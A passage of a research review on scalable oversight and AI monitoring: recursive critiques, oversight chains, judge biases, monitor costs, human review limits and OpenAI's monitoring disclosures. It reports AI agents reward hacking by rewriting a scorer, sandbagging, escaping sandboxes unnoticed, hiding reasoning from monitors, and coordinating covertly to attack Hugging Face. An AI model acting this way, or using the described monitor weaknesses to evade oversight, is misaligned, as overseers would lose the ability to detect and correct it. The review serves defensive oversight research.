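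The tree in *PaperBench* is simpler than the one in recursive reward modeling because models judge only the smallest requirements and a formula averages their verdicts up the tree. Averaging limits the effect of grading errors, since one wrong verdict among 81 equally weighted ones shifts the score by only 1.2 points. It also hides serious faults, because a paper whose main result is fabricated might lose only the same 1.2 points.

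### Replacing the tree with a reward model

A developer can run the full tree on a sample of attempts and train a reward model to predict the tree's verdicts on the rest. Running the tree on 1% of the 100,000 attempts would cost $3,600 instead of $360,000. But the reward model is accurate only on work that resembles its training examples, and the agent's work changes as the agent learns.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an early result from Atari video games. Researchers trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern with language models. The study trained small judges with 1.7 billion parameters and used them to train other models, all of which eventually earned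 very high rewards. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the quality of the trained models' output, as measured by a much larger judge, fell to a very low level. It fell less when the judges reasoned first.

Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole. A developer with a fixed budget should spread the 1,000 full evaluations over the whole run, because evaluations done on the first day can't detect tricks the agent learns later.

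### Critiques of critiques

Experiments on recursion have mostly studied critiques, since a critique is a simple kind of help with evaluation. Elasky and colleagues report that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to critique. McAleese and colleagues later trained critics to find bugs in model-written code.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. In its protocol, two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers and gives their own. A second-order critic also reads two such critiques, and a third-order critic also reads two second-order critiques. Because critics at each level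 read the same earlier texts, each level adds only two pieces of work instead of tripling the total.

The 32 participants, all college graduates, became more accurate at each level. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-order critiques and 94% for third-order critiques. A third-order critic spent about 14 minutes on a question, no longer than the people who answered it, but relied on six earlier answers and critiques. Based on the published times, total human effort per question was about 15 minutes for an answer, 44 for a critique, 74 at the second order and 104 at the third. Moving from the second order to the third took about half an hour more per question, and participants got two more questions right out of 64.

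Much of the improvement came from the extra effort rather than the recursion. When Wen and colleagues spent the same effort on a vote among ordinary critiques, the second-order critique was ahead by only 0 to 4 percentage points across five tasks. With 64 questions per task, differences that small could be due to chance.

In the harder test, people supervised AI. Wen and colleagues had two models write the answers and the lower-order critiques, using questions that the models answered better than the participants did. A person then gave the final verdict. The table shows how often the verdict was right.

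| Task and model | Unaided | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The large gain came from seeing the models' answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four settings, and adding another level hurt in three. These additions changed the results by only one to five questions out of 64, so they do not establish which depth is best. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether recursion helps when a model is always wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs help.

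When models judged models, further levels added little. Wen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B, acting as the critic, received two wrong inputs, it reached the right answer about 1% of the time at every level. When only one input was wrong, it was right 52% to 56% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but this comparison is still useful because an average over all questions would hide how rarely the critic recovers when both inputs are wrong.

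*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only the previous judge's output, later judges cannot have more information than earlier ones. A second judge may reason better about that output but cannot recover a fact the first judge left out. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that models share biases and that judges of judges mostly check consistency instead of truth. The proof does not apply when a helper can open the cited source or run the code, so a level that inspects the work is worth more than one that reads only a verdict.

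### Checking the faults that critics report

A critique of a critique is most clearly useful for catching invented faults. In *Counsel* (2026), people graded critiques of AI agents' work. One judge model's critiques were right only 58% to 60% of the time at high reasoning effort, though they were better than those it wrote at low effort.

For its mathematics model, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) first trained a verifier to give proofs the same scores as experts did. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing faults that were not there. The paper therefore added a second level, a meta-verifier trained to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and included its feedback in the verifier's training.

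Another system, OSVerify, uses one model to propose errors in a proof and another to examine each proposal, with 16 votes per error. As in a cascade, the second model cannot find an error the first one missed, but it lets the first model report anything suspicious without causing too many false alarms. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the aim is to detect as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a small limit. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that training let the system reject the same 58% of invalid proofs with just over a quarter of the compute.

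### A chain of overseers

Recursive reward modeling also assumes that each agent can be trusted to help supervise a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models this as a chain. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if the oversight succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

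They rate players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is *E*ᴳ and its opponent's is *E*ᴴ, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

A player who is 400 Elo points behind wins 1 game in 11. Splitting the gap into smaller steps gives the overseer a better chance at each step but requires more successes in a row. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable.

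Suppose the final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point in the game. The table shows the results of their formula for two games, one that gives the overseer a 600-point advantage at equal ability and one that gives it no advantage.

| Steps | Chain succeeds, 600-point advantage | Chain succeeds, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
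| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 44% | almost 0% |

When the overseer has the advantage, five or six steps are best, and adding more lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues prove that when a game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the ability gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step per 174 points. Without an advantage, a single step is best but almost certainly fails, so extra steps cannot make oversight reliable when the game favours the side trying to escape it.

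Engels and colleagues estimated players' strengths in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a secret enemy. In Debate, a judge picks the right side without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. They calculated the best chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer.

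| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the results for the other games but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, and the best number of oversight steps grew with the ability gap. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, so two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one for large gaps.

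These percentages come from lines fitted to single games. Engels and colleagues never ran a multi-step chain, and they assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. An early model that conceals its aims could make every later step more likely to fail, while a developer who notices a problem can retrain and try again. The models were also playing assigned roles. The results are better evidence about when depth can help than about how often real oversight would succeed.

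### Grading the same work again

A developer can also spend the budget on grading one piece of work several times and averaging the scores. This reduces random error but not bias. If a judge's scores are off by *b* points on average and vary randomly with standard deviation σ, the typical error after *m* independent grades is

√(*b*² + σ²/*m*).

With a bias of 0.5 points and a spread of 1 point, the typical error falls from 1.12 with one grade to 0.71 with four and 0.56 with sixteen, but more grades cannot bring it below the 0.5-point bias.

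Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested repeated grading on reward models that compare two short stories. Voting over 5 or 16 samples of the judge's reasoning made it only modestly more accurate, so they used one sample in training. They also graded each pair twice, with the stories in opposite order, and dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Unlike repeating the same prompt, swapping the order counteracts a preference for whichever story comes first.

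Letting the judge reason before its verdict is another way to use more compute. Judges that reasoned agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed test. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately trained better writers, according to the same reference judge. Even among judges that reasoned, a version that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that was right 82.3%. Accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to training results, as Egashira and colleagues also found with checkers for sums.

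This result seems to contradict the 2026 study of small judges, in which those that reasoned held up better in training. The choice of reference judge may explain the difference. Raychev and colleagues used one that answered immediately, while the other study used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons. In each case, the winning judges worked the same way as the reference. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by judges that answered immediately won 42, which is close to even. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods.

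High scores did not always mean good writing. In one setting, among the writers trained by a judge that answered immediately, the highest-rated one began 94% of its stories with the same line.

A larger judge was a more reliable use of compute than more votes. Among judges that answered immediately, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points in the writer's rating, and gains continued when the judge was larger than the writer. These are fitted averages from a small set of runs, and nobody compared size and voting at equal compute.

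Other work tries to reduce the compute each vote uses or make the votes more reliable. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the judge's written reasoning into internal states. With five votes per comparison, this judge was more than six times as fast as a similar one that wrote out its reasoning, and it was more accurate on some kinds of task and less accurate on others. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a reward model that writes several critiques and can use a second reward model to discard the poor ones before voting. The review reports that the first model kept improving with more samples, but filtering helps only if the second model can recognise a bad critique.

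### Choosing among more answers

Grading one answer many times differs from best-of-*N* sampling, which draws many answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With a flawed judge, best-of-*N* sampling can make results worse. Halder and Pehlevan (2025) analyse best-of-*N* sampling in a simple mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). In the model, a system draws *k* numerical answers, and a judge scores each by how close it is to the judge's own estimate of the correct answer.

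For example, suppose the correct answer is 1, the system's answers are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge believes the answer is 3. The system always returns the answer closest to 3.

| Answers drawn (*k*) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | about 2.4 |
| No limit | 4.00 |

At first the judge helps, because moving from 0 towards the judge's target of 3 also moves the selected answer towards the correct answer, 1. After about five draws, the selected answer overshoots 1, and with 100 draws the result is worse than with no judge. If the judge's target were 1, the error would keep falling roughly in proportion to 1/*k*², where *k* is the number of draws.

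Halder and Pehlevan prove that drawing more samples keeps helping without limit if the judge is close enough to the truth, but that there is a finite best number of samples if the judge is badly wrong. They also find that it can help to sometimes return an answer other than the one the judge rates highest. This suggests a risk in combining the two methods. Averaging many grades removes the randomness from the judge's choice, so a biased judge may select the wrong answer more consistently.

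Halder and Pehlevan saw similar behaviour with language models on school mathematics. When a small general model judged answers with a short prompt, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples. With a specialised judge that checked each step, errors fell almost steadily. They treat these experiments as qualitative support, not as a test of their formulas. A developer needs correct answers to compare against to find the best number of samples, because the judge's own score for the selected answer keeps rising as samples are added.

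### Recursion inside training

*RecurSE* (2026) comes closer to the original proposal by adding one level of recursion to a judge's training. The judge assesses a response, and a copy of the judge audits its reasoning and sets the judge's reward. Updating the copy along with the judge worked better than keeping it fixed. The improved judge also labelled training data that made another model better. But without correct answers from an outside source, the rewards eventually stopped giving useful guidance, and the judge got worse at unfamiliar tasks.

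This is still not recursive reward modeling as Leike and colleagues proposed it, because the copy was not trained on an easier task and does not help train a stronger agent. The other experiments also test only parts of the scheme. *PaperBench* tests how to divide an evaluation, Wen and colleagues test stacked critiques without training anything, and the work on reward models tests a single level of judgment. Engels and colleagues analyse a whole chain, but only theoretically.

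To learn whether errors accumulate, researchers would have to train at least three agents in sequence, each helping to evaluate the next, on tasks whose answers are hidden from the evaluators. They could then compare the last agent's errors with those of an agent trained by a single evaluator on the same total budget. None of these studies made that comparison, so the case for deeper recursion still depends mainly on the assumption that judging gets easier at each level.

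## What monitors miss when they read and reason less

Monitoring often relies on a single language model that reads an agent's run and scores how suspicious it looks, whereas recursive reward modeling spreads a judgment over many helpers. A developer can spend less on monitoring by showing the model less of the run, calling it less often, shortening its reasoning, averaging fewer samples or choosing a weaker model. People then review what the monitor flags, and their time is a separate limit.

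### The cost of monitoring one run

Pramod and colleagues write the cost of monitoring a trajectory τ as

κᵢₙ Σₜ ℓ(*V*(τₜ)) + κₒᵤₜ *N* Σₜ ℓ(*o*ₜ).

Both sums run over the messages *t* at which the developer calls the monitor. *V*(τₜ) is the part of the trajectory the monitor sees at that point, and ℓ counts tokens, so the first sum covers everything the monitor reads. In the second sum, *o*ₜ is the rationale and score the monitor writes, and *N* is the number of samples averaged into each score. The prices per token read and written are κᵢₙ and κₒᵤₜ, which vary about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. *N* multiplies only the written tokens, which assumes that all samples for a score share a single reading of the text.

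The table is based on a run of 60 messages of 500 tokens each, half of them from the agent. The monitor takes one sample and writes 100 tokens per score. The table uses Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5 because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical.

| What the monitor reads | Calls | Tokens read | Cost | Cost with caching |
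|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run, once at the end | 1 | 30,000 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Each agent message alone | 30 | 15,000 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| The whole history, at each agent message | 30 | 465,000 | $1.92 | $0.30 |
| The whole history, at every message | 60 | 915,000 | $3.78 | $0.45 |

The two cheapest monitors cost the same. One reviews everything the agent did, but only after the agent has finished. The other can stop an action but cannot connect it to earlier ones. Rereading the history solves both problems, but costs 16 to 31 times as much without a cache, or about 2.5 to 4 times as much with one. If the agent waited an hour for an experiment, the cache would expire and the saving would be lost.

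Once caching makes reading cheap, writing accounts for much of the cost. If the monitor in the third row averages five samples instead of one, its cost with caching rises from 30 to 54 cents, of which writing makes up 30 cents. If it also reasons for 1,000 tokens before each score, writing alone costs $3.30.

### What a longer view adds

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts to test monitors on two kinds of misuse together. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction, and the agent obeys it. The table shows detection rates for four models of different sizes from the same family, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs. Each monitor judges the agent's latest action from either that message alone or the full history.

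| Monitor size | Decomposition, message alone | Decomposition, full history | Injection, message alone | Injection, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 69.1% | 77.9% | 59.1% | 46.3% |
| 4 billion | 73.0% | 89.5% | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| 9 billion | 69.7% | 92.6% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| 27 billion | 83.6% | 94.9% | 75.1% | 99.8% |

The 9-billion-parameter monitor with the full history caught more of both attacks than the 27-billion-parameter monitor without it. It can also need less computation. In the 60-message example with caching, the smaller monitor would process 33,000 new tokens and the larger one 18,000. Because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, the smaller monitor would use about 60% as much computation in total, ignoring the small amount needed to use the cache. A developer who has to save money is better off using a smaller model than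 hiding the history, at least on this test.

That advice does not hold for very small models. A monitor with 2 billion parameters caught fewer injections when it had the history than when it saw one message. Small models also lost much more performance on injections than on decomposition attacks, so a developer who tested a small monitor on only one kind of misuse could easily overestimate it.

What the monitor was asked mattered more than how much it read. Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that both saw the full history. One rated the overall intent of the tasks and ran at every message, while the other rated the agent's current action and ran only at the agent's messages. With Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, the two caught similar shares of decomposition attacks, 95.6% and 94.3%. On injections, the action monitor caught 99.7%, but the intent monitor had no usable setting because it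 gave the maximum suspicion score to 63% of harmless runs. In those runs, the agent had received a malicious instruction and ignored it. Although the intent monitor made more calls, it was nearly useless on injections because it reacted to the instruction instead of the agent's response.

In another design, one call picks quotations from the history and a second call scores only those. With Gemma, this caught 93.2% of decomposition attacks and 99.5% of injections, close to the results with the full history. With Qwen3.6 27B, however, it caught 85.9% of decomposition attacks, compared with 94.6% for the full-history action monitor. Because the quotations are much shorter than the history, a developer could have a small model select them and a strong model score them. The strong model would then never see evidence that the small one left out, which is the same limit a cascade has.

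All these detection rates are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. One Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated all the tool results, and real attackers can invent misuse that no benchmark contains.

### Checking often enough to stop the harm

A monitor that reads everything may still detect harm too late if the developer runs it rarely. In the benchmark, the median harm window, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal, is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and only 2 for injections.

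Suppose a developer calls a full-history monitor at every tenth message. In the 60-message example, this cuts the uncached cost from $3.78 to $0.43. A window of 10 messages always contains one of these checks, but a window of 2 contains one only 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the monitor can first see the harmful action only after the agent has completed it. The monitor might still detect the same share of injections by the end of the run, but it could no longer prevent most of them.

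Frequent checks do not guarantee good timing either. The Gemma action monitor caught 94.3% of decomposition attacks, but even at the threshold that gave the best timing, its first flag fell within the harm window in only 43.3% of them. Most of the other flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. An investigator may welcome an early flag on a phishing draft, but a system that halts the agent at every such flag would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

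The 43.3% is also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold on the same runs they used to measure timing. When they set the threshold beforehand using separate harmless runs, the share of well-timed flags fell to 21.4%. Detection stayed high at 96.0%, so a developer who looked only at detection would not notice the drop in well-timed flags. False alarms occurred on 13% of harmless runs.

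### Longer reasoning and more samples

Pramod and colleagues also tested four kinds of prompt with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They measured AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful run above a random harmless one. On decomposition attacks, reasoning raised Gemma's AUC by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Where the study recorded token counts, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its AUC fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points. With one of the prompts, its output grew from 235 to 23,573 tokens per run. At the Opus price, the longer output would cost 47 cents instead of half a cent.

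OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, found that extra computation did help its weak monitor, especially when the monitor had access to the agent's reasoning. The two studies' results probably differ because one required the monitor to infer more than the other. In the misuse benchmark, the evidence is often an openly harmful act such as emailing stolen passwords, and most monitors already had an AUC above 0.90 on decomposition attacks without long reasoning. A weak monitor watching a strong agent has more to infer, so additional reasoning can help more.

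The OpenAI study also found that agents with longer written reasoning were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore use part of the oversight budget on the agent, by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and performs equally well. This makes the agent easier to monitor but takes more computation in total. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its replies also improved monitoring.

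A monitor whose reasoning is cut off can perform worse than one that was never asked to reason. Pramod and colleagues limited the length of each reply and treated a reply that ended without a score as the lowest possible suspicion. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used the entire allowance on reasoning without reaching a score. Its AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than guessing, while its output rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per run. A developer watching the false alarm rate would see nothing wrong, because such a monitor rarely flags anything. Pramod and colleagues suggest also counting how many different scores a monitor gives, which in this case had dropped from 303 to 10.

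Averaging several samples gives the developer more thresholds to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per call. Its AUC on decomposition attacks was about 0.95, similar to that of the other models. But flagging every run that scored 9 or more also flagged about 14% of harmless runs, above the 10% limit. Raising the threshold to 10, the next possible value, eliminated false alarms but detected only 54.9% of attacks. An average of five scores can take values such as 9.4, which would allow a threshold between 9 and 10.

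One sample can still be enough. GPT-5.6 Luna, which also gave a single score per call, caught 96.1% of decomposition attacks as an action monitor. The Haiku result comes from only 290 runs, so it shows how a coarse scale can lower detection but not how often this happens.

Several copies of one monitor share the same blind spots. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and colleagues in which three different monitors improved results 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same one. A developer with the budget for three samples may do better to ask the monitor three different questions, or to use three models.

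### When the agent's reasoning misleads or disappears

Letting a monitor read the agent's reasoning usually takes little extra compute, but it can lower detection when the agent is mistaken. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a software tester's commentary, describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI reviewer searched more than 140,000 transcripts. Claude had wrongly reasoned that its environment was simulated, and the reviewer believed it. The reviewer flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw that reasoning, compared with about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

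Here the longer view made the monitor much worse, and more reading of the same kind would not have helped. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would catch cases that only one view reveals. This at most doubles the compute, but it also combines the false alarms from both views. The choice of view also depends on the behaviour the developer wants to catch. An agent that rewrites its own test leaves evidence in its code, while one that deliberately does a task badly may leave evidence only in its reasoning.

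That evidence is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that make AI agents monitorable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for four of the properties.

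Monitoring a model's written reasoning relies on the model needing to reason in writing. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. If a model can plan a harmful step without writing the plan down, a monitor won't find the plan in its written reasoning, even with a budget large enough to read every word.

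Monitors also benefit when models cannot control what their reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low control across leading models and called this reassuring for safety. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

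Monitors that read only actions have also become less reliable. AISI asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that it is still useful against harm that takes many steps.

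The fourth property that monitoring depends on is that models behave the same whether or not someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. These results weaken the evidence behind any cost-accuracy curve, because developers measure detection in tests and then rely on it in use.

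In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Base models that predict text better can solve more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model. Together with AISI's results, these findings mean that a developer who keeps the same monitoring budget from one model to the next should expect detection to fall, and should measure it again for each model.

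### Human review as the last budget

Someone has to act on a monitor's flags, but people can review only a limited number of transcripts. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluations for cheating, it found that people could not feasibly review every transcript, so it used AI reviewers to help.

METR had the same problem when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. It still warned that its AI analysts might have made errors nobody had caught. One of them, GPT-5.6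 Sol, often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Anthropic's reviewer did.

Hall and Thompson then tested how well five AI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, audit such records. They used transcripts that METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled. The agents in the transcripts had either hacked their rewards or deliberately hidden what they could do (sandbagging). Every auditor caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and changed the scoring function so that it would always pass.

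At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is less certain to apply in practice, because most of those agents had been told to sabotage their tasks, and the researchers then edited the instructions out of the agents' reasoning. Both cost and refusals limited the choice of auditor. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented this.

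Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of work. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 98% detection rate, that ratio implies misbehaviour in about 3% of runs. If only one run in a thousand were bad, the same auditor would produce about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

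A developer with few reviewers therefore has to raise the threshold. Suppose agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose also that the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless runs follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises.

| False alarm rate | Harmful runs caught (of 100) | Runs to review | Hours at 10 minutes each |
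|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 5,075 | 846 |
| 1% | 56 | 1,055 | 176 |
| 0.2% | 35 | 235 | 39 |
| 0.05% | 21 | 71 | 12 |

Five people can review about 240 runs in an eight-hour day. To stay within that limit, the developer has to accept a detection rate of about 35%, although the monitor could catch 80% of harmful runs with enough reviewers. Keeping the threshold low and reviewing a random 235 of the 5,075 flagged runs would be much worse, because it would find only about four harmful runs. A published detection rate at 5% false alarms is little evidence of safety unless the developer can review that many alarms.

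When human reviewers have limited time, saving on the monitor also does more harm than it appears to. In the same model, a better monitor that catches 91% of harmful runs at a 5% false alarm rate would catch 55% at 0.2%. The monitor in the table would miss 11 more of every 100 harmful runs than the better one at the 5% rate, and 20 more at 0.2%, the rate reviewers can handle.

Real monitors may not have a usable threshold at the stricter settings. Pramod and colleagues found no threshold with at most 2% false alarms for five of the six combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type. Too many harmless runs had received the maximum score, so no threshold could separate them from harmful runs with the same score. The developer would then have to review a random share of the top-scoring runs or use another monitor to rank them.

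Reviewers also spend time on some flagged runs in which the agent has already refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues tested runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With thresholds set to flag 10% of ordinary harmless runs, most of the action monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, in response to steps that led up to the refusal. A service that receives many malicious requests and refuses them correctly could spend much of its review capacity on such runs.

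Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad run. People do not need to check every flag to make this estimate. If an auditor flags 8% of all runs, catches 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the share of bad runs is about (8 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 4%.

The method works poorly for rare behaviour. If one run in a thousand is bad, the auditor flags 5.075% of runs, almost all of them in error. If the true false alarm rate were 5.1% instead of the assumed 5%, the estimate would more than double, from 0.10% to 0.23%. Measuring a false alarm rate that precisely takes tens of thousands of harmless runs, which people must again check.

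People can also notice things that the automated auditor does not. In an experiment on its pre-release audits, Anthropic found that its automated auditing agent, working alone, caught only one of three saboteur models. A human auditor supplied the signal needed to catch the other two by spending a few hours reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. The agent had ranked the right transcripts near the top but had not drawn the right conclusion from them.

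## What laboratories spend on monitoring and what they disclose

Most public figures on how AI laboratories monitor their own agents come from OpenAI. At the start of 2026, the company mainly monitored its coding agents and a few high-risk training runs. By August, it required monitoring for most tool use by its strongest models, because unmonitored agents had broken into another company.

### 99.9% of coding traffic

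In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models. The main monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that reviews came within 30 minutes after an interaction ended, which is too late to stop a harmful action.

The system created little work for people. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or six or seven a day, and many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming.

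Either no agent schemed in those months, or the monitor missed the ones that did. As evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. Critics also asked whether a scheming model would report on copies of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that collusion was a concern but said that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory.

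The 99.9% figure also applied only to coding. If coding made up 60% of agent activity at a company and nothing else had a monitor, overall coverage would be just under 60%. A reader could easily mistake the figure for company-wide coverage, though OpenAI claimed no more than it had measured.

### An evaluation without a monitor

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, and that some had mistakenly received impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700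 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's monitoring was not running on this evaluation, and Henry (2026) concludes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that monitoring had not been tried, and so had not failed. According to the company's incident report, which Henry quotes, the system OpenAI has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

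The dates make OpenAI's claim plausible. The first message on the main board went up on the evening of July 8, and the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11, so a monitor had well over two days to raise an alarm. The agents also often stated explicitly in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the scorer. But the claim concerns a system that OpenAI expanded after the incident, and an incident OpenAI has already studied is easier to catch than an unforeseen one.

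A much weaker monitor might have been enough here. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. If a monitor detects only 10% of such runs and its misses are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. Independence is doubtful, since one monitor may miss all 50 for the same reason. Any monitor would still have had some chance, but none of the runs were covered, so the monitor's quality made no difference.

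METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before the July evaluation.

### Monitoring at 20% of inference

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all inference and training runs that used tools. OpenAI had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its leading models and their main reinforcement learning runs.

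The new rule requires a monitor for every reinforcement learning run or evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, the rule extends to all inference with tools. The rule would have covered ExploitGym, since it uses tools and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the July experiment.

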